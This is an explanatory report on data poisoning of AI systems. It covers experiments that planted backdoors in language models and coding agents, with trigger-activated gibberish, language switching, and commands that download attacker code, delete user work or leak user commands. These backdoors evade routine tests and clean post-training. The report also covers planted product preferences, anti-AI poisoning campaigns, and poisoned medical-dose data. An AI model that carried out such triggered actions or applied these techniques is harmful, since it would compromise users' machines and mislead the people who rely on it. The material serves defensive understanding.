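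One small piece of evidence from outside the laboratory supports this way of estimating survival. The junk page that *Anti-AI in the Wild* traced from the Nepenthes maze into FineWeb came from a crawl that had captured 34 pages of the maze. When the researchers ran archived copies of the maze through FineWeb's filters, 3.0% survived. At that rate, about one of the 34 pages should survive, and they found one. A single page is too little to confirm a rate, and the site served only junk, so the result is weak evidence about comments under genuine articles.

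Outsiders cannot repeat even this check on most commercial models, because AI companies that run their own crawlers do not publish what those crawlers fetch, what they keep or how the companies filter it. A company may strip comments from every page, which would bring the inclusion probability for this route close to zero. Or it may use looser filters than Dolma 3's and let more poisoned text through.

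## How few poisoned documents it takes to change a model

A false document that survives filtering does harm only if training on it changes what the model does. In earlier pretraining experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, corrupting a larger model takes more poisoned documents, because larger models train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead, and found that it was for one simple backdoor.

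### The same 250 documents at every size

The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio developers use to estimate how much data a model of a given size needs. The researchers also trained the two smallest sizes at half and double that ratio, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

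The planted behaviour was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic, which took part in the research, explains that someone could put such a phrase on a website to make models useless when they read the site. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, before the model learned to follow instructions.

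The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a model gave every token it wrote a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training.

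The results were similar but not identical across model sizes. In Anthropic's charts, the smallest model finished with a rise of about 240 from 250 poisoned documents, while the three larger ones finished above 400. With 500, all four finished between about 355 and 460. Training the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual data separates the effect of clean text from that of model size. For both models, this fourfold change in clean data made little difference to how many poisoned documents it took before the gibberish began.

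Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which switches the model's output from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on and hardly at all on the share. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages in more than 80% of tests, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

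### Why a count and a percentage give opposite impressions

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. For the largest model, the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The table gives the same calculation for each size and shows how many documents of that length an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
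|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The attacker has to write 250 documents whether the model is small or large. Those documents make up a smaller percentage of a larger model's training data, which can make the risk seem lower, but the percentage falls only because the developer has added more clean text. A larger dataset also draws on more pages where the attacker could place the documents. If the attack required 0.1% of the data instead, the attacker's work would grow almost 22-fold between the smallest model and the largest, and size would give some protection.

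A small extension of the straight-line model, y = wx, shows how a count can matter more than a share. In the original example, a thousand copies of each honest record almost cancelled the false one, because all the records affected the same slope. A backdoor involves an input that the honest records do not contain. Let t be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the model be

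y = wx + vt

The honest records (x, y) are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), all with the trigger absent (t = 0). The poisoned record has x = 3, y = 0 and the trigger present (t = 1). With w = 1 and v = −3, the model y = wx + vt fits all four records exactly, and it would still do so if we added a million copies of the honest records. It answers correctly unless the trigger is present.

Real training moves the parameters in small steps, so one record is not enough. Suppose w stays at 1, v starts at 0, and each pass over a poisoned record closes 1% of the remaining gap between v and −3. After k passes, 0.99^k of the gap remains, which is 37% after 100 passes and 8% after 250. Honest records do not move v, because t is 0 in all of them. The 1% is invented for illustration, and a language model has no single parameter reserved for a trigger. But Souly and colleagues suggest that the model may similarly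 need a certain number of successive training steps that include poison. When they put more poisoned examples in each step, the attack took more examples in total.

Percentages remain useful for damage that isn't tied to a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison worsens a model's predictions on ordinary text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly follows

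Δ ≈ C ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Adding clean text lowers ε and so reduces the damage. In a smooth model such as the straight line, the exponent a would normally be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents measured in language models were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and with the length of training. A count therefore suits a backdoor, and a percentage suits a general loss of quality.

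Even for a backdoor, a count of documents doesn't show how long they are. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Graf and colleagues' survival rates imply that an attacker would have to post 6,300 comments for 250 to survive, but this estimate doesn't account for length either. Their test comments averaged about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain only about 3% as much poison as Souly and colleagues used. An attacker who posts comments may therefore need many more than 250 to survive.

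### A backdoor that outlasts clean post-training

Souly and colleagues measured their pretraining backdoors mainly before post-training, and post-training might have erased them. In a small test, they taught the model that had the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor's success fell almost to zero. However, they aimed this training at the planted behaviour, which a developer who did not know about the backdoor could not do.

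In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the developer does not know about the poisoning. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then used three stages of post-training on clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The stages used example answers, human judgements about safe answers, and practice on tasks that a program could check. Hu and colleagues say that Souly and colleagues had already shown that such backdoors survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues say that they did not assess this for realistic post-training.

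The planted behaviour was more dangerous than gibberish. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to issue a command to download a program from the attacker's server and run it on the user's machine. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the model's release.

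They tested each trigger on about 1,000 requests and ran every request 32 times. For the headline figure, they counted a request as a success for the attacker if the agent issued the harmful command in at least one of the 32 tries. The single-try figure is the share of all tries in which it did so. These results are for the ordinary-text trigger after all post-training. Each is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

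| Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |

Hu and colleagues prefer the higher figures because an agent in use encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Those figures are reasonable if the attacker wants to get into any machine at a large company. For one user making one request, the relevant figure is the single-try rate, which is about 50% with the largest model.

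The gap between the two columns also reveals how uneven the backdoor was. If every request to the 1.7-billion-parameter model had the same 10.9% chance, the share with at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.109)^32 ≈ 97.5%

The measured share was 51.9%. Some requests, and some training runs, must have been far more susceptible than others.

The rare-symbol trigger was much less effective. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the agent issued the command in 1.8% of single tries, and at least once over several tries for 10.5% of requests.

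Routine testing would not have exposed either backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned agents were about as good as the clean one at ordinary command-line tasks. They never issued the harmful command on a standard set of 300 requests. They issued it in at most 0.06% of tries when given the requests from the rare-symbol test without the trigger.

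Post-training on clean data even made the backdoor activate more often. Just after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once for 30.2% of requests with the ordinary-text trigger. After the first stage of post-training, it did so for 92.0%, because it had learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. The two later stages barely changed the figure. A developer who tested the model just after pretraining would have underestimated the danger.

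### How much less poison would do

Hu and colleagues' full dose, 0.1%, was roughly half a million documents of about 200 tokens each. They also tried smaller doses, but had enough computing power for only one training run at each. In a 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-symbol trigger, the full dose gave at least one success in 32 tries on 20.0% of requests. The rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The slight rise at the lowest dose is probably noise, as the researchers say.

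Hu and colleagues had a 0% success rate with 250 documents in all five combinations of model size and trigger that they tested. The smaller amount of poison may explain why their result differs from that of Souly and colleagues. At 200 tokens each, the 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the poison in the earlier experiment. The behaviour was also harder to plant, because the agent had to reproduce a particular command after three stages of clean training. Hu and colleagues' runs with 2,500 documents used about 500,000 tokens, which is closer to the earlier volume, and still produced a very weak backdoor or none.

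It is unclear how many poisoned documents the more effective trigger, ordinary text, needs. Hu and colleagues tested it in the 4-billion-parameter model with 250 documents, and the attack failed. With half a million, it succeeded for 92.7% of requests. They did not test any number in between, so the number needed could be a few thousand or a few hundred thousand.

### A planted preference that fades

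Graf and colleagues also trained models to see how surviving text would affect them. Their results on model size suggest the opposite. They planted a preference for one company or product over a rival, using three pairs: two car makers, two aircraft makers and two vaccines. The preference needs no trigger and is meant to appear whenever somebody compares the two.

The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then gave each model clean post-training on chat and safety examples. To measure the preference, they took pairs of answers that were identical except that the two names were swapped, and checked which one the model rated as more likely. A model with no preference would favour the attacker's choice about half the time.

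Before post-training, the poison clearly affected models of every size. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model favoured the attacker's choice 73.9% of the time, against 55.3% for a clean model of the same size, a difference of 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of that difference remained after post-training.

| Parameters | Shift before post-training | Shift after | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
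| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Graf and colleagues tested each pair of names on 20 questions they had kept out of training, so the difference between 0.9 and 2.6 points deserves little weight. The overall decline is much larger. Poison made up a fixed percentage of each dataset, so the largest model trained on 20 times as much of it as the smallest, but the decline still occurred.

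### Why larger models kept one and lost the other

The dispute over model size predates both studies. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported that larger models were easier to poison with 100 examples. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the planted errors as one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models on average learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data faster, but that Google's Gemma 2 models probably showed the reverse. Neither paper examined whether poison from pretraining survives later training.

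Hu and colleagues used the same poison rate as Graf and colleagues, 0.1%, so the rate cannot explain why their results disagree. The difference in how they measured success does not explain it either. Hu and colleagues required only one success in 32 tries, a generous standard that makes their figures look larger beside the average shift in preference that Graf and colleagues measured. But Hu and colleagues' single-try results also rise steeply with model size, from 0.7% to 50.9%.

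Whether the effect of poisoning survives clean training more likely depends on the kind of behaviour it produces. In the extended straight-line model, honest records did not change v because none of them contained the trigger. Clean post-training may also leave a backdoor unchanged, because the trigger seldom or never appears. A preference between two car makers, or a false belief about a medicine, involves words that appear in ordinary text, so clean training has more chances to weaken it.

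Some evidence supports this explanation. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted several backdoors in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on clean web text for 20 more steps, about 84 million tokens, and the backdoors still worked. When they instead trained the model to ignore one trigger, several of the other backdoors weakened too. But 20 steps is a short test. When Souly and colleagues continued clean pretraining for at least 1,700 steps, their language-switching backdoor slowly faded.

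The design of the documents probably mattered as well. Hu and colleagues compared documents that state the planted rule as a fact with documents that show an assistant following it in conversation. In the largest model, documents stating the rule made the backdoor work at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests with the ordinary-text trigger, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. A trigger alone therefore does not ensure that a backdoor survives. The researchers suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite an imitated pattern but do not correct a belief.

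Graf and colleagues' documents all consisted of a question and an answer, so they resembled the weaker design. The researchers compared versions with and without labels marking the speakers, and at the two largest model sizes the unlabelled version had almost no effect after post-training. Their texts were also less varied, with only 40 question-and-answer pairs in each experiment. At the 0.1% rate, the largest model must have trained on each pair more than 20,000 times. Hu and colleagues spread their documents across thousands of technical topics and many styles so that the association would carry over to new situations.

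The two studies also mostly cover different model sizes. Graf and colleagues' largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, fewer than the middle-sized model in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Some of Hu and colleagues' single runs do not fit a steady rise with size. With 50,000 documents and the rare-symbol trigger, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% on the 32-try measure, while the 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.8%. The smaller model had trained on a smaller amount of clean text, but the large differences between runs at the full dose make chance a plausible explanation too.

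Researchers could separate these causes by planting both behaviours in the same models, with equally varied documents and the same post-training. Nobody has done this yet, so the evidence shows only that one well-designed backdoor survived better in larger models, within a range of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It does not show that larger models are more vulnerable to every kind of poisoning.

### Triggers that never appear in the data

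*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that searching the training data for a known trigger can fail, because a model can learn to connect a prompt with a response when neither is in the data. Each training text shifts a model's parameters in some direction. The researchers used their own model to find texts that shift them in nearly the same direction as the secret prompt and response would. Training on enough of these texts has a similar effect to training on the secret pair itself.

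The experiments used models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The purpose was defensive: a dataset's owner could add such texts before publishing the dataset and later check whether someone else's model had trained on it.

The check looks at whether each token of the secret response is among, say, the 20 that the model considers most likely. The model's vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never trained on the dataset would pass for a given token with a probability of

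20 / 49,136 ≈ 0.0004

A model is then extremely unlikely to pass for many tokens in a row by chance. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, Bouaziz and colleagues put the probability of their result arising by chance at about 1 in 10^55. But a token can be among the 20 most likely without the model ever writing it, so this effect is much weaker than getting an agent to issue a harmful command. Larger models again seemed more sensitive.

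The method's substitute texts read like scrambled words. A standard quality filter rated all of them as low quality, so a developer using such a filter would have removed them. It is still unknown whether fluent text could produce the same effect. If it could, neither a search for the trigger nor a filter for bad prose would find the poisoned documents.

### How far the results reach

All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and nobody has shown that the trends continue at larger sizes. Hu and colleagues expect the leading models to be at least as vulnerable, because poisoning was still becoming more successful at the largest size they could afford to train. Anthropic considers it unclear whether a small, fixed number of documents would still be enough to poison larger models.

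Training methods also differ, because many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say the effect of this stage on poison is unknown. The command they planted was always the same string, and they did not test whether a model could learn to insert a different, well-hidden flaw into each program it writes.

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get it through collection and filtering, which Anthropic considers a greater obstacle than the number of documents. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to post about 12.6 million comments to get half a million documents into the training set, even if moderators removed none of the comments.

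## How one poisoned source reaches many deployed services

A poisoned model does no harm until somebody puts it into a service. Most companies build such services by reusing datasets and models that others have published, retraining on newer data and letting the finished service search the web. Hershkovitz notes that poisoned data can spread through these ordinary practices without anyone breaking into a protected system. The people affected may see only an answer that depends on the false record.

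The table shows four paths from a public source to a service. They differ most in timing, which determines how much correcting the source helps.

| Path | When the poison arrives | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dataset | When a developer releases a model trained on it, often months later | As long as anyone uses that model | Retraining on a clean copy, or withdrawing the model |
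| Shared model | When a developer puts the downloaded model into a service, perhaps the same day | Until the developer replaces the model | Switching to a clean model; ordinary fine-tuning may not be enough |
| Periodic retraining | At the next update | At least until the following update | Retraining on corrected data |
| Retrieval | Within hours or days of the false page going online | Until the service stops finding the page or a stored copy of it | Correcting or blocking the page and refreshing stored copies |

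### A deleted slur that reached Snapchat

A false record can spread this way even when no model learns from it. On 10 August 2018, a user of OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, gave New York City an antisemitic name. The project fixed the vandalism within two hours and blocked the user, according to OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018). Twenty days later, the name appeared on the maps in Snapchat, Foursquare and the bicycle-hire service Citi Bike.

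All three companies got their maps from Mapbox, a supplier that used OpenStreetMap as one of its sources. The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018) reports that the edit entered Mapbox's review process even though OpenStreetMap had already reversed it. Mapbox's software flagged the edit on 16 August, but a human reviewer approved it by mistake, and it reached the public map two weeks later.

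Gundersen, Mapbox's chief executive, wrote the same day in *Zero tolerance for hate speech* that the software had marked the edit as significant because it renamed a major place. It had not treated the wording as an additional risk, because part of the new name is a common word in legitimate labels. Villarreal (2018), in *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name*, reported for the Associated Press that the same person had tried to make more than 80 changes and that Mapbox had blocked all but this one.

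One mistake in 80 is small, but Mapbox was blocking an average of about 50 incidents of OpenStreetMap vandalism a day, or about 18,000 a year. If its reviewers wrongly approved one in a thousand (a hypothetical rate), about 18 would reach the map each year. A second reviewer with the same error rate would cut that to about one every 55 years, if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. Gundersen promised redundant reviews of this kind.

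Mapbox removed the name 57 minutes after a customer reported it, but users had been exposed to it for four hours, and some phones kept showing a stored copy for longer. BuzzFeed News reported that Snapchat's support team told users it could not fix the map immediately because the data came from another company. OpenStreetMap had already corrected its own data. According to VentureBeat, the apps that used Mapbox had more than 420 million monthly users, though that is Mapbox's total reach, not the number of people who saw the slur.

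The label was easy to recognise as vandalism, and it appeared under the name of a well-known city. A wrong speed limit or a misplaced clinic could have spread the same way without any customer reporting it.

### One dataset, many models

A poisoned dataset spreads more slowly than the map label did, because developers have to train and release a model before anyone can use it. It also lasts longer, because correcting the dataset fixes only later downloads. Earlier downloaders still have the old files and the models they trained on them. Carlini and colleagues could have poisoned at least 800 downloads in six months, so a maintainer might have to trace hundreds of separate copies.

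Attackers can target the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning as well as web-scale collections. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, an account of security research at the business-software company ServiceNow, describes how someone could contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. The company's researchers tested this by pairing a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action in the training examples.

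Not every model trained on a poisoned dataset will learn the same falsehood. Developers filter and mix their data differently, so the poisoned records may be left out of one training set but remain in another. But when several models do learn it, a user can no longer detect the error by comparing their answers. Suppose two services each give a particular wrong answer 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will give it in one case in 10,000. If both errors come from the same poisoned records, the figure could be as high as one in 100, and the user will take the agreement as confirmation.

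### A tampered model in several coding tools

A developer who downloads a finished model also gets whatever its maker trained into it. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft published research on this danger for coding agents, which read a programmer's files, write code and run commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

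*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, measured how well a poisoned checkpoint works. It shares three authors with *Trained to betray*. The researchers fine-tuned two openly available models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on data built from about 2,400 solved coding tasks, and poisoned a share of the examples. The poisoned examples were meant to make the agent delete the user's work, leak the user's commands or open the machine to the attacker when the trigger appeared in something the agent read.

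The researchers then placed the trigger in five well-known software projects that were not part of the fine-tuning data. With half the examples poisoned, the attack succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials, depending on the model and the kind of damage. With a quarter poisoned, it succeeded in 33% to 63%. With 10% or less, it never succeeded on these projects, although the researchers tried the lower rates with only one of the three kinds of damage.

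At those percentages, an attacker who publishes a whole model has an advantage over one who adds examples to somebody else's dataset. The publisher controls all the fine-tuning data and can poison half of it. An outside contributor would rarely supply even a tenth of a large shared dataset, though a tenth of the data in this study was only about 240 examples. Syros and colleagues did not vary the dataset's size, so their results do not show whether a few thousand poisoned examples would work in a much larger one.

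Further training on clean tasks did not remove the backdoor. The attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% for the larger one. The runs were short, at most 22 steps on 100 to 200 tasks, so longer fine-tuning might weaken the backdoor. However, Hu and colleagues found that a different command-running backdoor survived three full stages of clean post-training.

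The smaller poisoned model outscored the original on a test of command-line tasks, 35.6% to 31.0%. Syros and colleagues argue that such scores would give people a reason to adopt it. The comparison favors the poisoned model because the original had not received the extra training. The larger model's score on a test of real software bugs, by contrast, fell from 54.3% to 47.3%, mostly because it ran out of time more often, so a careful buyer might reject it for being slow without suspecting a backdoor.

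One tampered model can enter several products. The researchers wrote their poisoned examples in the format of Anthropic's Claude Code, where the attack succeeded in 97% of trials with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. In Pi, an open-source coding tool, the attack succeeded in 74% and 77% of trials without any adaptation. In OpenAI's Codex, the rates were 37% and 63%. The researchers could also restrict the backdoor to Claude Code. The trigger then never activated it in Pi, so a developer who tested the model only in Pi would have missed it.

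A popular download can be unsafe. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, reports that in May 2026 a repository that reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list contained a program that stole users' information. The program was ordinary malware packaged with a model, not poisoned training data, but a poisoned model could attract users in the same way. Developers can scan a model before using it, and AI News reports that researchers tried one such scanner on 47 deliberately backdoored models. If developers find a backdoor, the surest remedy is to replace the model in every product that contains it.

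### Retraining on a fresh copy

Some services retrain at intervals on a new copy of a database. The interval affects both the chance that a false record gets in and the time it stays. Suppose that the record remains in the source for d days and that the developer copies the source every T days, with T longer than d. If the record appears at a random moment, then

chance that a copy catches it = d / T

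and a caught record stays in the service for T days, until the next retraining. The average time it spends in the service is therefore

(d / T) × T = d

Retraining less often makes accidental errors rarer but longer-lasting, so the average time a service carries an error stays the same. If a false record stays in a database for ten days, a monthly copy has a one-in-three chance of including it, and the error then lasts 30 days. A yearly copy has about a one-in-37 chance of including it, but the error then lasts a year. Counting the copies that miss the record, the average is about ten days in both cases.

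An attacker who uses frontrunning poisoning does not depend on chance, and slow retraining helps them because the false edit stays in the service until the next retraining. A service that learns continuously from its users, as Microsoft designed Tay to do, can pick up poisoned data within hours.

The calculation assumes that the developer trains the model from scratch each time. Many developers save money by continuing from the existing parameters. Training on the corrected record then has to undo the effect of the false one, which may take more than one update. It may never affect a backdoor whose trigger does not occur in the new data.

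### Jokes in search summaries

Poisoned content reaches AI services much faster through retrieval than through any path that involves training. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, gives an example from early 2026. It quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the best hot-dog-eaters among technology reporters. The page ranked the journalist first, citing a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini, were repeating the claim.

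The subject was easy to capture because nobody else had written about it. A Reddit group has since managed something similar with one of the most reported-on people in the world. Its members invent news for AI companies to collect, and it had 46,000 followers within months of its creation in January 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews calls the group r/poison, while Reddit's spokesperson calls it r/poisonai.

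One post falsely claimed that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after Vice President Vance bit him. For some time afterwards, when people asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead, it answered that he had died of rabies on that date. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the answer partly to the coordinated campaign behind the post and partly to the AI inventing connections between sources. The answer had apparently been corrected by the time AdNews wrote about it in August.

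Millions of pages mention Trump as a living president, but few state outright that he is not dead, so a search for news of his death may have matched the joke better than it matched accurate pages. DuckDuckGo's summary also left out the signs that the post was a joke. The post gave Vance's age as 205 and cited an article written in red crayon on a restaurant's colouring sheet, but DuckDuckGo's users saw only a short sentence with a date and a cause of death. The satire is clear to readers on Reddit, and Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts "clearly satire".

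Schurter (2026) reports in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson, that the members wanted to draw attention to problems with AI. Others in the movement hope to spoil future models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the aim as making AI systems too unreliable to trust, and warns of collateral damage. Users receive the false answers, although the protest is directed at AI companies.

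Poison Fountain is an openly hostile campaign against AI training. It began in January 2026 by calling on website owners to hide links to its corrupted material where AI crawlers would find them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran the campaign's output through several filters. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the campaign as wanting "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A person involved told the technology site The Register that the members work for major US AI companies, but the claim rests on that one source.

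Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain has changed a working model. Some of its text would survive developers' filters, but it would not necessarily change a model trained on it. The volunteers' clearest success so far is a false answer in a search summary, which did not require them to affect training.

### Retrieval or training?

The dates suggest that chatbots retrieved both the rabies story and the hot-dog page rather than learning them in training, although AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" the rabies story and Schneier's title for the hot-dog case refers to training data. The hot-dog page reached the chatbots in less than a day, far too little time for a company to collect it, train a large model and release the result.

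DuckDuckGo's AI tools use other companies' models. Dellinger lists several, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and Mistral Small 3, both released in 2025, before the Reddit group existed. The list also includes newer OpenAI models, but they are very unlikely to have learned the story in training, because OpenAI would have had to collect the posts and release a retrained model within the 18 days between Trump's supposed death and Dellinger's article.

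In less obvious cases, the simplest test is to ask the same model the same question with search turned off. If the false answer disappears, it probably came from retrieval. If it remains, it is either stored in the model's parameters or a hallucination. Investigators can also give the retrieved pages to a different model. If that model produces the same falsehood, the pages are enough to explain it.

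A clean result without search needs careful reading. If a model gave the false answer 3% of the time, there would still be a chance of

0.97^100 ≈ 4.8%

that it never appeared in 100 attempts. A hundred correct answers therefore make a rate above 3% unlikely but do not rule out a lower one. They reveal even less about a backdoor whose trigger the tester does not know.

The company that runs the service has better evidence if it logs the pages it added to each question. It can then repeat the question without a suspect page. Outsiders can only correct or take down the public page and wait, and the false answer may persist for days in a stored copy, as it did on phones with the map of New York. Both causes can also operate together, since a model that learned a false claim in training may be more likely to accept a retrieved page that repeats it.

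### A wrong answer about a housing allowance

A city might run a chatbot to advise residents on benefits, including a housing allowance for people with savings of up to 10,000 pounds. The chatbot would search the city's own pages and a guide that volunteers maintain, because the guide explains the rules in plainer language.

On Monday, somebody changes the limit in the guide to 6,000 pounds. The edit looks like a routine update after a new budget. A volunteer who checked it against the regulations would reject it immediately, but nobody checks until Thursday.

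The city's software copies the guide on Monday night. It could hold back any page with a changed amount of money until an employee has reviewed it. A general filter for spam or bad writing would miss the change, because only one figure differs and the sentence is still well written.

On Tuesday, a woman with 8,000 pounds in savings asks whether she can claim. The search ranks the guide above the city's page because the guide's wording is closer to her question. If the city had restricted searches on eligibility to official pages, the chatbot would not have received the false figure. Instead, it receives both pages. Its developers could have instructed it to report any conflict between them and refer the user to an adviser. Without that instruction, it takes the figure from the top page and tells her that she does not qualify.

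The city could also ask the chatbot a fixed list of questions every morning and compare its replies with answers staff have approved. A question about the savings limit would have exposed the error before she asked. A link under the answer is a weaker safeguard, because it leads to a guide with the same false figure. Hershkovitz describes this danger for government analysts, who may consult the same corrupted sources as their AI systems.

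The woman does not apply, so no caseworker catches the mistake. If the chatbot had instead wrongly told someone that they qualified, an official would have checked that person's savings before paying.

On Thursday, a volunteer restores the correct limit. The city copies the guide only once a week, so its chatbot keeps giving the wrong answer until the following Monday night.

Meanwhile, a contractor downloaded the guide on Wednesday and turned it into 5,000 practice questions and answers for fine-tuning the city's next model, 70 of which depend on the savings limit. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning, but a false fact has no trigger, so 70 may or may not be enough here. The contractor could have compared the figures with the regulations, or downloaded the guide again before training and looked for changes. If the contractor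 did neither and the model learns the false limit, that limit may reappear months later in answers for which the search finds no relevant page. The guide has already been corrected, so editing it again would not fix those answers.

The city also has to find the people it misinformed. If it had logged which pages each answer drew on, it could identify the conversations that used the false figure and contact the residents who had left their details. Otherwise, it could only publish a correction, which the woman with 8,000 pounds might not see.

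## What poisoned medical data does to treatment advice

Researchers have measured how much poisoned data changes the treatment of individual patients. Their main test case is warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow margin between a dose that causes bleeding and one that allows clots to form. The right dose varies widely from person to person, and a model can help doctors estimate it. An international consortium of research centres has published a dataset for this purpose, which records patients' backgrounds, reasons for treatment, other medicines, variants of two genes and warfarin doses.

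In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues trained models on this data to predict doses and searched for the false records that would do the most damage.

### The attacker's problem

The models were linear regressions, which work like the straight line y = wx but with 167 inputs instead of one. Training chooses the parameters, θ, that make the error L as small as possible on everything in the training set. That includes the honest records D and the false records P:

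θ(P) = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

The attacker wants the resulting model to do badly on real patients, and so looks for

the P that maximises W(V, θ(P))

where W is the model's error on V, a set of genuine patient records. The second problem contains the first, because the attacker can't tell how harmful a set of false records is without working out which model it would produce.

The false record (3, 0) from the straight-line example solves this problem for a single record, if x and y must stay between 0 and 3. A false record (x, y) changes the slope by

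x(y − x) / (14 + x²)

and no permitted record changes it more than (3, 0), which lowers it by 9/23. With 167 inputs and dozens of false records, the attacker has to search for an answer. Jagielski and colleagues started with a set of false records, retrained the model, and adjusted each record in whichever direction raised the error. They repeated this until the error stopped rising. All the false values stayed within the range of the real ones, so a check for impossible values would not have found them.

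### How far the doses moved

The table gives the results when false records made up 20% of the training data, the highest rate in the experiment. Ridge and LASSO are two common forms of linear regression.

| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (ridge) | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

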